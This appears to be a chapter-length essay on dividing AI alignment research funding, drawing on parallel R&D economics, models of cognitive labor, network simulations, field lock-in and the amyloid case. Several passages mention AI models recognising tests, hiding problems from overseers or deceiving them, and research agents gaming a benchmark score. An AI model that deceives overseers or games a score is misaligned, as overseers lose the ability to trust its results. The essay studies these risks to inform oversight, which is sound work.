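A director or a panel also has to decide how widely to spread the money. The UK AI Security Institute divided £27 million among 60 alignment projects, whereas ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a single organisation. Economists and philosophers have worked out when each approach makes sense, but almost all their models assume that everyone wants the same result.

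### Nelson's fighter aircraft

In the 1950s the US Air Force tried to specify new weapons completely before development began. Economists at RAND, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, thought this was a mistake because early cost estimates had usually been wrong. Nelson (1959) argued in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* that it could be more efficient to start several competing projects while they were still cheap and choose between them later.

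Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, works through an example that Nelson published in 1961. The Air Force wants a new fighter, and a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. The design has a 40 per cent chance of being good, in which case finishing it costs another $50 million and takes another 20 months. If the design is poor, finishing it costs $100 million and takes 50 months.

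In Nelson's example, the Air Force should expect to spend $90 million over 58 months if it builds one prototype. If it builds two and develops the better one, the expected cost falls to $88 million and the expected time to about 51 months, because the Air Force is less likely to be left with only a poor design. A third prototype cuts the time to about 46 months but raises the cost to about $91 million. Nelson assumed that each month of delay cost $1 million, which made three prototypes the best choice.

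Scherer points out that Nelson overlooked an alternative. The Air Force could build one prototype, scrap it if it was poor, and try again, up to three times. This would cost only about $80 million on average but take almost 66 months. Compared with building three at once, the Air Force would save about $10 million but finish about 19 months later. That is a good trade if a month is worth less than roughly $540,000. Weitzman, Newey and Rabin, in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, similarly criticise the "crash program" mentality and recommend treating research funding as a series of decisions.

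The choice therefore depends on how soon people need the result. An alignment director who expected dangerous AI within three years would run several approaches at once, while one who expected it in thirty could start with the most promising and learn from its failures. Even a director in a hurry would not want to fund everything, since the RAND economists found that the benefit of adding another approach fell rapidly after the first three or four.

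Nelson's example depends on a condition that Abernathy and Rosenbloom made explicit in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (1969). In a passage that Lenfle quotes, they define a parallel strategy as pursuing several approaches to one task "when successful completion of any one would satisfy the task requirements". These approaches are substitutes, while approaches that must all succeed are complements. Uranium and plutonium were substitutes in Groves's case because a working bomb made of either would do.

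The Air Force uses its agreed goal to decide which prototype is better and when it can stop paying for the others. Suppose instead that an alignment director funds one team to detect hidden goals in AI systems and another to study how chatbots affect their users, and that the detector works. A director who fears takeover might close the chatbot project and move the money. Researchers who care about Social Judiciousness would be baffled, because their problem would still be unsolved.

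Parallel research can still be useful when the goal is disputed. Scherer notes that his early results also assumed that one success was about as good as another and that a further success added little. He finds that the case for working in parallel is stronger when further successes do have value. But the funder then has to say what each success is worth, and experts with different conceptions of alignment will give different answers.

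### Kitcher's chemists

RAND's economists were advising an organisation that could give orders. The philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how scientists should divide themselves between methods, and whether they would do so without being told to.

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models out of toy parts. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to work, so each chemist sensibly chooses it. Kitcher writes that they "are still working on the problem," because in his story only the toy models could have revealed the structure.

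The best division of scientists among methods depends on how much each additional scientist contributes. In one of Kitcher's formulas, a method with n people working on it succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the method's chance of success with unlimited labour and k measures how quickly the probability approaches p as people are added.

In an invented example, ten teams want to detect hidden goals in AI systems. They can use inspection (looking inside the neural network) or testing (watching how the system behaves). If n teams work on an approach, its chance of success is q(1 − e^(−0.3n)), where q is the maximum chance, 0.6 for inspection and 0.3 for testing. One team brings the chance to about 26 per cent of q, five teams to 78 per cent and ten to 95 per cent, so the last few teams add very little.

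If all ten teams choose inspection, they have a 0.57 chance of success. If three of them move to testing, the chance that inspection works falls only to 0.53, and testing now has a 0.18 chance of working. If the two approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.47 × 0.82), or 0.61, and no other split gives a higher chance.

The independence assumption strongly affects the result. Kitcher simplified the algebra by assuming that the two methods could not both succeed. On that assumption, the same 7 to 3 split gives 0.70 and a 6 to 4 split gives 0.71. If testing can work only when inspection can too, the 7 to 3 split gives 0.55, which is worse than putting everyone on inspection. A funder should therefore look for approaches that would fail for different reasons. Two kinds of behavioural test offer less protection than they appear to, because a model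 that recognises tests might pass both.

Concentration is also better when an approach needs a lot of labour. If the 0.3 in the formula were 0.05, ten teams would achieve only 39 per cent of an approach's potential, and all ten should work on inspection.

Kitcher also claims, more surprisingly, that vanity can help. He imagines scientists who care only about winning a prize for the discovery, and assumes that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. A method therefore becomes less attractive as more people use it. If the ten teams behaved like this, and only one of the two approaches could work, eight would settle on inspection and two on testing. Their chance of success would be 0.68, close to the best possible 0.71 and well above the 0.57 they would get if every team conscientiously chose the better approach.

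The prize does not help if an approach needs several teams to make much progress. Suppose, using another of Kitcher's formulas, that four teams can achieve an approach's full potential but one team alone achieves only 16 per cent of it. With all ten teams on inspection, each has a 6 per cent chance of the prize. A team that left for testing by itself would have slightly less than 5 per cent, so it stays. If two left together, each would have 7.5 per cent. Kitcher concludes that a laboratory head who can move several people at once may benefit the whole community. This is an argument for authority in research, but it supports many laboratory heads who make their own choices rather than one director for the field.

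*The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens 2003) uses a similar model to explain why scientists credit a discovery only to whoever makes it first, even if another team finishes just a week later. Strevens argues that this rule distributes effort efficiently when later successes add little benefit to society, as is usual in science.

When experts disagree about the goal, a later success may still add a great deal of benefit. For example, a way to stop chatbots encouraging delusions would still be useful after another team had learned to detect hidden goals. The two teams would probably also get credit from different people. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, criticise Strevens for treating the scientific community as if it awarded prestige collectively, when in practice individual scientists credit the people whose work they know. The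 economist Thomas Schelling, for instance, became famous for a model of racial segregation, although James Sakoda had published a more general version first. Rubin and Schneider's own model shows that credit can accumulate with well-connected scientists, and that this can pull researchers away from the best division of labour. AI safety and ethics researchers mostly cite their own side, so neither group has much to gain in reputation from solving the other's problems.

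### Ten teams with a disputed goal

Suppose now that the ten teams can either learn to detect hidden goals or make AI systems more reliable. Detection would count as success under Takeover Avoidance, and reliability would count under Task Reliability. Both have a q of 0.6. The funder has a credence, or degree of confidence, of 0.6 that Takeover Avoidance is the right conception and 0.4 that Task Reliability is.

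The table compares this case with the earlier one and two others. Where only one conception counts, each figure is the chance of success weighted by the funder's credences.

| What counts as success | Values of q | All ten on one approach | Teams split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either approach working | 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.61 (7 to 3) |
| Each approach, but only under its own conception | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.47 (6 to 4) |
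| Both approaches working | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.22 (5 to 5) |
| Each under its own conception, but reliability cancels detection | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.34 (6 to 4) |

When the goal is in dispute, ten teams on detection still have a 0.57 chance of producing a detector. But the funder is only 60 per cent confident that a detector is what matters, so the programme is worth 0.34. If four teams move to reliability, detection has a 0.50 chance of success and reliability 0.42. Weighted by the funder's confidence in each goal, these chances add up to 0.47, the highest value of any split. This calculation does not need the independence assumption, because the funder never counts both successes at once.

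The same 6 to 4 split would have been worth 0.71 if everybody had agreed that either success was enough. The dispute reduces the research's value by a third, even though every team does the same work.

Someone certain of Takeover Avoidance would think the split lowers the chance of success from 0.57 to 0.50, while someone certain of Task Reliability would think it raises the chance from zero to 0.42. The takeover camp loses little because the last four teams on detection were adding so little, and this is the best argument for spreading money between conceptions. The camps could also bargain, since the reliability camp gains enough from those four teams to offer a lot in return.

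The weights are harder to justify than the arithmetic. A credence of 0.6 makes sense if the experts disagree about facts, such as whether capable AI is likely to seek power. If they disagree about what people should value, the 0.6 is more like a share of influence that somebody has to assign. The panel would then again face the problem of dividing a budget by majority vote.

The calculation also treats a success as equally valuable under either conception. Many people who fear takeover would object that human survival matters far more than better products. If a success against takeover were worth twice as much, the best split would move only to 7 to 3. If it were worth ten times as much, all ten teams should work on detection. With twenty teams, however, it would have to be worth about 200 times as much to justify putting them all on detection, because the twentieth team would add almost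 nothing. These thresholds depend heavily on the invented formula, but in general, the more researchers a field has, the harder it is to justify putting all of them on even the most important problem.

Complements are different because both approaches must succeed. A funder might think, for example, that AI will be safe only if people can both detect hidden goals and make systems reliable. Putting all ten teams on detection would then not make AI safe, however well they did. With five teams on each approach, and again assuming independence, the chance that both work is 0.22. Ranking the approaches better would not improve this low chance. The funder needs more teams, and ten on each approach would raise it to 0.33.

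The last row of the table represents the conflict that Jha and colleagues worry about, in which more reliable models are also better at deceiving their overseers. If success in reliability makes any detector useless, the value of the 6 to 4 split falls from 0.47 to 0.34. That is no better than putting all ten teams on detection, and even the best split gains less than 0.01. If there is only a 50% chance that reliability ruins the detector, the 6 to 4 split is worth 0.41, so it is still worthwhile.

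More reliable models might also make takeover more likely even if nobody had a detector. If that harm were more than two-thirds as large as the benefit of a detector, every team that worked on reliability would reduce the total value, and all ten teams should work on detection. The study of hallucination and scheming that Jha and colleagues proposed would help a funder decide, because a small effect would favour splitting the money and a large one would favour concentrating it.

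### Simulated scientists

All these calculations treat the chances of success as known. In practice, scientists learn about an approach by trying it, and they may abandon a good one after bad luck.

Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) describes four medical researchers comparing a new treatment with an old one. They put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the two who favour it try it. The new treatment is in fact better, but by bad luck both get results that count slightly against it. When all four share their results, even the most optimistic researcher's confidence falls to 0.46. All four then use the old treatment, which teaches them nothing about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about her colleague's result, her confidence would have fallen only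 to about 0.56, and she would have tried the new treatment again.

Zollman tested this idea by simulating small groups of scientists. Each scientist began with a random opinion of the new method, used whichever method seemed better, and updated that opinion after seeing their own results and those of the scientists they were connected to. In some groups, the scientists formed a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results. In others, one member of the ring was also connected to everyone else. In the rest, all the scientists were connected to each other. Zollman ran each arrangement 10,000 times.

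The rings found the better method most often and the fully connected groups least often, but the fully connected groups were much faster when they succeeded. Zollman then tried every possible network of up to six people and again found that groups with fewer connections were slower but more reliable. In a sparse network, unlucky results mislead only a few people, so somebody keeps using the better method long enough to show that it works.

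If a director ranks every project by the latest results, one misleading experiment can end an approach across the whole field, much as it can in a fully connected group. Among Zollman's six-person networks, those with more connections were more likely to fail, but having one unusually well-connected member made no difference, so the results do not show that a central figure is harmful in itself.

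The effect is also much narrower than Zollman thought. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated the simulations with a wider range of numbers. Zollman had compared two almost equally good methods, which succeeded 50 and 50.1 per cent of the time. In groups of ten, the advantage of the ring shrank to less than 2 per cent when the better method succeeded 51 per cent of the time, and vanished at 52.5 per cent. The advantage was also small in larger groups. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, fully connected groups found the better method in 99.12 per cent of runs and rings found it in all of them, but the rings took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the connected groups.

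Isolation therefore helps only when a problem is hard, meaning that there are few researchers, little data and methods that are difficult to tell apart. Rosenstock and colleagues observe that it is odd to keep good data from people in these circumstances. They would rather have some researchers stubbornly continue with an unpopular theory, or have everyone require more evidence before abandoning a theory. They also caution that nobody knows which real communities resemble which models.

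Research on hidden goals in AI may well be hard in this sense, because there is little evidence about systems more capable than today's. But people who expect such systems soon can hardly accept a hundredfold delay. A funder could get most of the benefit by publishing every result and guaranteeing a few unpopular approaches funding for several years.

Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg criticised Kitcher's and Strevens's models and took a different approach, which Weisberg describes in *Division of Cognitive Labor*. They treat research as the exploration of a landscape. Each point is a way of approaching a topic, and its height is the value of what scientists would learn there, which they can discover only by trying that approach. In a simulation published in 2009, they placed two kinds of scientist on a plain with two hills. Followers preferred to go where others had already been, and mavericks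 avoided those places. The mavericks explored the hills much better, and adding a few to a population of followers made the followers more productive.

The result, which would give a director a good reason to hire some contrarians, did not hold up well. In 2015 Jason McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson identified errors behind Weisberg and Muldoon's conclusions. They showed that scientists who seek out new approaches do not necessarily do best, and argued that the simulation had not established any benefit from mixing the two kinds of scientist. They also extended the model to more complicated landscapes and found reason to doubt that scientists gain much there by learning from each other. How useful mavericks are seems to depend on the shape of the landscape, which researchers do not know in advance.

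Shahar Avin added a central funder to such a landscape, which makes the model much more like the situation in alignment research. The funder could choose projects by peer review, picking those that looked best given existing knowledge, or choose some or all of them at random. On large landscapes, random choice did significantly better than peer review. Reviewers can recognise value only near areas that have already been explored, so they keep directing scientists back to those areas. This limitation mattered less on smaller landscapes. The result is a reason for funders to consider lotteries, though trials with real grants are better evidence of how lotteries work.

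In Avin's simulation, the funder does not need to know in advance where the valuable research is, but everyone agrees on how valuable it is. People with different conceptions of alignment would disagree about that. Better facial recognition, for example, might be valuable under Task Reliability but harmful under Social Judiciousness if an abusive police force were going to use it. Choosing projects at random would still spread scientists across different lines of research, but the camps would disagree about whether they had found anything valuable.

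### What the models assume about success

Kitcher's most general formulation gives every scientist a separate goal for the community and defines the best division of labour relative to each goal. He then assumes that all the goals are the same, because the problem "only becomes more complicated" otherwise. This is a fair simplification for most of science, since chemists who disagree about methods will usually still recognise the structure of a molecule when they see it. Kitcher himself assumes that any answer is "recognizably either correct or incorrect".

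The models also assume that scientists can easily move from one approach to another. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, stresses the practical difficulties of moving them and the importance of planning their training. *Diversity, rationality, and the division of cognitive labor* reverses Kitcher's question, starting with scientists who have fixed skills and look for problems that suit them. This fits alignment rather well, since someone who has spent ten years studying how recommender systems affect teenagers cannot immediately switch to inspecting neural networks. A 6 to 4 split may therefore require the funder to train new people, and in the meantime the money will tend to go to work that existing researchers already have the skills to do.

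The scientists in Zollman's model also agree on how to interpret evidence, unlike alignment researchers. They start with different opinions, but they all know how likely each result would be if the new method were better and how likely if it were worse. Every result therefore shifts their opinions in the same direction, and with enough data they end up agreeing. Alignment researchers who dispute whether success on a weak model is evidence about a strong one would not reach agreement by running more experiments, however freely they shared the results.

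False successes are perhaps the most serious omission. When Kitcher turns from methods to theories, he assumes that any theory that overcomes all its known problems is correct, an assumption he calls "very optimistic". In alignment, a safety method could overcome every known problem because the AI had learned to hide the remaining ones. Suppose that all ten teams work on detection, as before, and that a quarter of their failures look like successes. They would report a working detector about 68 per cent of the time, and roughly one in six of those reports would be wrong.

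In Nelson's example, the Air Force could safely cancel its other prototypes once it had a fighter that flew. If an alignment funder cancelled rival projects after a successful test, it would lose the people best placed to find out whether the success was real. It would make more sense to keep at least one rival team and pay it to look for mistakes in the winner's detector.

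## How central direction can fix a field on one approach

A funder that keeps a rival team to look for mistakes in the favoured approach must go on paying people it thinks are probably wrong. That is hard to defend when money is short, and harder still if everyone who judges the team's work comes from the favoured approach. A field can become fixed on one approach without anyone intending it. The director writes one conception of alignment into a call for proposals, and somebody turns it into a benchmark. Laboratories then hire and train people who do well on the benchmark, and those people review the next round of proposals.

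A later director can undo each of these steps, but the later ones take longer and cost more.

### From a call for proposals to the next reviewers

Every call for proposals excludes some work. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, opened a call named Project Tailwind for people who want to found new organisations. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of the field's funders, reports that Coefficient lists the initiatives it wants and automatically filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. This suits people who fear AI takeover, but a proposal to study how chatbots affect lonely teenagers would probably not reach a human reviewer, however good it was.

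A funder can reverse this step by publishing a different call, as Coefficient did under its former name, Open Philanthropy. In November 2023 it invited proposals for benchmarks of AI agents. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, quoted in Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* (2026), found that 68 per cent of the $28 million in technical safety grants it recorded for 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarking. The 2023 call probably explains much of that share. In February 2025 the organisation issued a far broader call, offering about $40 million across 21 research areas. A change like this takes a few months of staff time and wastes some work by applicants who had prepared for the old priorities.

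Benchmarks are harder to replace. To compare two training methods, a laboratory needs somebody to turn the conception into a test with a score. In 2021 researchers at Anthropic proposed that a language model should be helpful, honest and harmless. The following year they released a large set of human judgments about which of two answers was more helpful or less harmful, but the raters did not judge honesty. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found that other researchers used these data to train and evaluate models, and that many adopted the three words as their guiding principles.

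To replace a benchmark, researchers have to build a new test and run the old methods on it, because scores on different tests aren't comparable. That takes months and a lot of computing power. They also lose the record of steady improvement that helped persuade funders to support them, and whoever had the best score on the old test has a reason to object.

Retraining people takes longer still. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for work on AI safety, took over Coefficient's career grant programme in September 2026. Manifund reports that BlueDot offers up to $200,000, and generally at least $20,000, to a person switching to AI safety or biosecurity. If moving an established researcher from one conception of alignment to another cost $100,000, a director could move a hundred of them for $10 million. Large funders can afford that, but the researchers would still need years to become good at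 something new. A doctoral student who starts today will finish in about 2031.

Funders then choose reviewers who know the field, usually people who have published in it and won its grants. Jha and colleagues suggest that the main conferences should have separate submission tracks for different kinds of alignment research, each with its own pool of reviewers. This would cost little money, though the organizers would have to give up some control. It might also deepen the split between camps, since each would face only sympathetic reviewers. And it works only if qualified reviewers exist. If nobody has trained students in a rival approach for ten years, the director has to pay for training first and wait for the students to become qualified.

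The order of the repairs therefore matters. A broad new call for proposals achieves little if the same reviewers still use the old benchmark to choose which ones to fund.

### Fields that lose a leading scientist

This account is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can assign directors to some sciences and not others. The nearest thing to an experiment is the death of a dominant scientist. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. They used software that groups papers by subject to identify 3,076 small subfields where these scientists had worked. They matched these with about 31,000 similar subfields whose eminent scientists had lived, and compared how the two groups developed afterwards.

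The number of papers by the dead scientist's former co-authors fell by about 21 per cent relative to the comparison group, while the number by everyone else rose by about 9 per cent. Most of the increase came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. The number of their papers among the most-cited 1 per cent of all biomedical papers rose by about 38 per cent, but the number in the least-cited quarter did not rise. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions and brought in more recent ideas from elsewhere.

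Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to challenge a famous person on that person's own subject. The increase was larger after the deaths of the most highly cited stars. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had been turning down their rivals' grants and papers. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on US National Institutes of Health grant review panels, and another three edited journals.

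A director of alignment research would have a star scientist's fame and would also control the grants. There is some evidence that control over grants makes a difference. In the subfields of the most eminent stars, outsiders published about 14 per cent more papers after the star's death if few or none of the star's collaborators had served on grant panels. There was no increase where more of them had. This is only a correlation from a fairly small group of subfields, but it is what one would expect if the choice of reviewers helps to keep an approach in place.

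The deaths changed the direction of research more than the amount. After five years, the outsiders' extra papers roughly made up for those the former co-authors no longer wrote. The outsiders' total output did not rise, so they must have written less on other subjects. Citations also measure attention rather than truth. Azoulay told the American Economic Association that "the blocked contributors of today will be those doing the blocking tomorrow," so the deaths do not open a field permanently.

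Outsiders staying away would matter less if the insiders' results were reliable. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, tested this using 51,292 published claims that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a human gene. They compared the claims with data from a programme in which robots had tested thousands of drugs on human cells. They counted a claim as replicated if the robots' data showed a change in the same direction, which would happen about half the time by chance.

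Their main analysis covered 2,493 claims that had support from several papers and a clear result from the robots. For each claim, they measured how far a few authors dominated the papers about it. The odds of replication were about a third as high for the most centralised claims as for the least centralised. If all the papers supporting a claim came from a small group of overlapping authors, the claim was about as likely to replicate as one from a single paper, even when there were many papers.

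Agreement between papers was also misleading. Pairs that shared an author agreed 98.9 per cent of the time, compared with 88.9 per cent for pairs that did not. A director who saw near-unanimous results from one group of closely connected laboratories might mistake them for strong evidence.

Danchev and colleagues cannot show that centralisation caused the failures, since independent teams may be more attracted to true claims. They also measured who writes the papers, not who pays for them. By their standard, a community would count as decentralised even if a single director funded all twelve of its laboratories, provided the laboratories had different staff and methods. But a director would be tempted to fund the same successful collaborators again because, as Danchev and colleagues acknowledge, people who have worked together before are more productive.

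### The amyloid hypothesis

Alzheimer's research is the most famous case of scientists accusing their own field of fixing on one approach. The brains of people with the disease contain plaques of a protein fragment called amyloid-beta. In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed in Science that the build-up of amyloid sets off the rest of the disease, including the death of brain cells. They had good reason to think so, because mutations in the gene for amyloid's parent protein cause a rare inherited form of Alzheimer's. Companies spent the next 25 years developing drugs against amyloid, and the drugs kept failing.

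In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley reported in STAT on interviews with more than two dozen scientists who had pursued alternatives to the amyloid hypothesis. They said that its believers had influenced who got grants, posts and space in the best journals, and that this had delayed a treatment by years. Their accounts resemble the steps described above, but people whose proposals have failed aren't the best judges of why, and some of their ideas may have lost because they were worse.

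The case of the drug aducanumab is better documented. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration approved it because it cleared amyloid from the brain, although the agency's outside advisers had not been persuaded that it helped patients. Clearing amyloid is a success only if the amyloid hypothesis is right, so the agency had in effect accepted the favoured theory's benchmark in place of the outcome patients cared about. The manufacturer, Biogen, gave up the drug in 2024.

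The defenders replied by pointing to two later antibodies. In a trial that van Dyck and colleagues published in 2023, 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's took either lecanemab or a placebo for 18 months. On an 18-point scale of how badly dementia affects someone's life, the placebo group got worse by 1.66 points and the lecanemab group by 1.21, which is 27 per cent less. A trial of donanemab with a similar number of people also found slower decline. Both drugs can cause swelling or bleeding in the brain.

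After these results, it is hard to argue that pursuing amyloid was simply a mistake. They don't show that the money was well spent, because a difference of 0.45 points is small and nobody knows what rival ideas would have achieved with the same support. In a review published in April 2026, Cochrane reviewers pooled 17 trials of seven antibodies and judged the average benefit too small to matter to patients. Critics objected that the reviewers had mixed the two successful drugs with older ones that had failed. Some trials of rival ideas have also failed. In November 2025 Novo Nordisk announced that semaglutide, a diabetes and obesity drug that some researchers hoped would work by other routes, had not slowed the disease in two large trials.

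So the charge that amyloid research crowded out a better approach remains unproven and may be unprovable. But everyone in the dispute agrees that a treatment should slow patients' decline, and they can measure that decline without assuming any theory of what causes it. This shared test let the field discover that clearing plaque wasn't enough, and later that it might help a little. Researchers with different conceptions of alignment have no equivalent test to use if they come to doubt a benchmark.

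### Who pays for alignment research

No director runs alignment research, but one organisation, Coefficient Giving, supplies a very large share of its philanthropic money. Most of Coefficient Giving's funds come from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. On Manifund's estimates, it gave $409 million of the roughly $566 million that the main AI safety funders gave in 2025, or 72 per cent. For 2026 it expects to give about $1 billion out of $1.85 billion, or 54 per cent. The figures are rough and count some money twice. They also cover much more than alignment research, and leave out government programmes and the research that AI companies do themselves.

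Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives figures for a narrower category that covers technical safety, security and training new people. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to this category in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone.

Coefficient's share is falling because other funders are growing faster. The largest newcomer is the OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund expects to give about $250 million in 2026. It owns a large stake in OpenAI, gives AI safety researchers no way to apply, and by November had not published a list of its AI safety grants. Some of the other funders are also less independent of Coefficient than they look. Moskovitz is supplying $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round this year, and BlueDot received $25.6 million from Coefficient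 in 2025.

Few people decide where the money goes. Coefficient has 43 grant staff on teams that focus on AI, so $1 billion works out at about $23 million each. In a recruiting post, *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a member of its staff estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. The arithmetic suggests the estimate is reasonable, although a recruiter has a reason to stress how much influence the job offers.

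Research can still be varied when its funding is concentrated. The 21 areas in the 2025 call ranged from attacks on current models to the theory of how neural networks learn, and a rich funder can afford to support ideas that smaller ones would find too risky. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient also asked other donors to join it. However, it usually finds projects through its own research instead of waiting for applications, so a better proposal won't help a researcher whose work its staff wouldn't think to look for. Nearly all of this money is for preventing catastrophes, so the projects differ mainly in how they pursue one conception of alignment.

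### The charge that the field has already narrowed

Some critics think alignment research has already locked in. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe a community whose ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They studied its online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They conclude that the community's proposals "have converged around a narrow set of technical solutions" and do not engage with work outside its ideological and disciplinary boundaries.

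Ahmed also helped test part of this claim two years later, in a study by Smart and colleagues. They started from four influential papers about training AI on human preferences or feedback, and gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They kept the 94 that were about aligning AI with human values, and at least two team members read each one and answered a fixed set of questions about it.

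Smart and colleagues found that 79 per cent of the papers neither defined nor described values, and 91 per cent did not say whose values they meant. About 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for values, typically by asking someone which of two answers was better, and 90 per cent treated values as measurable. The researchers trace this to economics, where theorists often assume that people's choices reveal what they want. They worry that the practice will become fixed before anyone has justified it.

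The result is less surprising given how the papers were chosen. Anyone who collects papers that cite work on learning from preferences will find many papers about preferences. A search that began with work on hidden goals, or on proofs that a system is safe, would have given a different result. The readers also agreed only about 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defined values, and chance would account for much of that agreement. They were more consistent on whether a paper treated values as measurable, agreeing 89 per cent of the time.

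Smart and colleagues have therefore shown that one large branch of the field has settled on a method, but not that the whole field has. Ahmed and colleagues' point about disciplines is better supported. The UK's Alignment Project drew on many technical fields, but it judged all the work by a single standard that someone from sociology or law might have questioned.

The same branch also shows that researchers can adopt a benchmark for their own reasons, without a director ordering them to. Preference data are cheap, and anybody can download them. They give reviewers a number to compare with last year's, and companies found that the method made chatbots people liked using.

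### Research by AI agents

Benchmarks matter more once AI agents do the research. An agent can try hundreds of ideas in a week, but most of that speed is lost if a person has to judge whether each one worked. Agents are therefore most useful where a computer can calculate the score.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, introduced such a score. To imitate people overseeing an AI cleverer than themselves, the researchers trained a strong model on answers from a weaker one, mistakes included. They then measured how much of the gap the strong model closed between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. A score of 0 means that it did no better than the weak model, and a score of 1 means that it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers.

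In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Alignment Researchers*, an experiment that used this score. Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached 0.23. Nine copies of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel, reached 0.97 after another five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' best method also scored 0.94 on new mathematics problems, but only 0.47 on coding, and it produced no significant improvement when the researchers used it to train one of Anthropic's commercial models.

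Two details of the experiment bear on lock-in. The agents sometimes raised the score without solving the problem, for example by running a piece of code to see whether it worked instead of learning from the weak teacher. Anthropic's researchers caught these tricks and threw out the results. When the researchers did not give each agent a different starting point, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress. The researchers also said they had picked a problem with a single objective measure of success, and that most alignment problems have none.

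This favours Task Reliability, whose tests are the easiest to automate. People who fear takeover can plant a hidden goal in a model and score agents on finding it, but a planted goal may be easier to find than one the model developed on its own. Social Judiciousness is even harder to automate, because agents cannot speed up how long it takes for a system's effects on its users to appear.

Suppose a useful result costs $1 million in either reliability or the study of social effects, and then agents cut the cost in reliability to $100,000. A funder who gives each area $5 million now gets 50 results from reliability and five from the study of social effects. If reviewers compare the two by results per dollar, they will move money into reliability, even though it is no more important than before.

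Funders could also draw the opposite conclusion. If ten per cent of the money now buys as much reliability research as the whole budget used to, the rest can go to problems that agents can't score. Their decision depends on whether they focus on the results they have already funded or on the problems that remain. Automation also makes one step of lock-in much easier to reverse, because a director can move a thousand agents to a new benchmark in an afternoon without retraining anybody. This only works if someone still has the skill to design the benchmark.

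The agents may not make good reviewers, though. Smart and colleagues use "alignment without humans" to describe the trend of replacing human raters with language models because people are slow, expensive and inconsistent. In some of the papers they read, people played no part in deciding what counted as aligned. A model that judges other models applies the standard it learned in training. Human reviewers also apply standards they were taught, but they had different teachers and can be argued with, whereas a thousand copies of one model will tend to make the same mistake.

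They also quote Burns and colleagues' assumption that there is "No need to solve human values" before aligning an AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe. This is sensible if later researchers, human or AI, do return to the question. By then they may have inherited many years of results, tools and benchmarks from people who set it aside.

### The case for commitment

Thomas Kuhn, from whom alignment researchers have borrowed the idea of a paradigm, thought that scientists needed some lock-in. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that people who share a paradigm can stop defending their foundations and study a few narrow problems "in a detail and depth that would otherwise be unimaginable." Before the mid-eighteenth century, anyone who wrote about electricity had to start again from first principles and choose which effects to explain. Once researchers accepted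 a common theory, they could design special equipment and use it far more systematically.

Kuhn also thought that commitment helps scientists find out that they are wrong. Someone who has spent years refining a prediction will notice a small discrepancy that someone with vague expectations would miss, and will know that it matters. Kuhn compared changing paradigms to retooling a factory, which is too expensive to do without a real need.

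Some of the studies that seem to give the strongest evidence against central direction also acknowledge that it may have benefits. Azoulay and colleagues note that gatekeeping may be useful when a field is young, because it lets people build on shared assumptions and methods. Most alignment researchers would say their field is young. The prospect of controlling a field may also encourage people to take the risk of starting one.

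Decentralisation does not guarantee variety either. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, few of which are centrally directed. They compared the ranking of each subject's 50 most-cited papers from one year to the next. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.25 in a subject that published 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one that published 100,000, so the ranking changed much less in the larger subject. Between the same two sizes, the share of new papers that tended to displace earlier work instead of building on it fell from 49 per cent to 13 per cent.

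Chu and Evans think that overloaded readers and reviewers can make sense of a new paper only by relating it to work they already know, so authors present their ideas as extensions of famous papers. New ideas that arrive too quickly also compete for attention, and none gets enough. Chu and Evans cannot rule out other causes. In their supplementary information, they discuss the possibility that small fields explore until they find fruitful ideas, which then make the fields grow. In that case, the famous papers might deserve their fame.

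If alignment research grows as fast as its funding, it could settle on one approach just because researchers copy one another. A central funder could make this worse by rewarding already popular work, or counter it by funding work that others have stopped reading.

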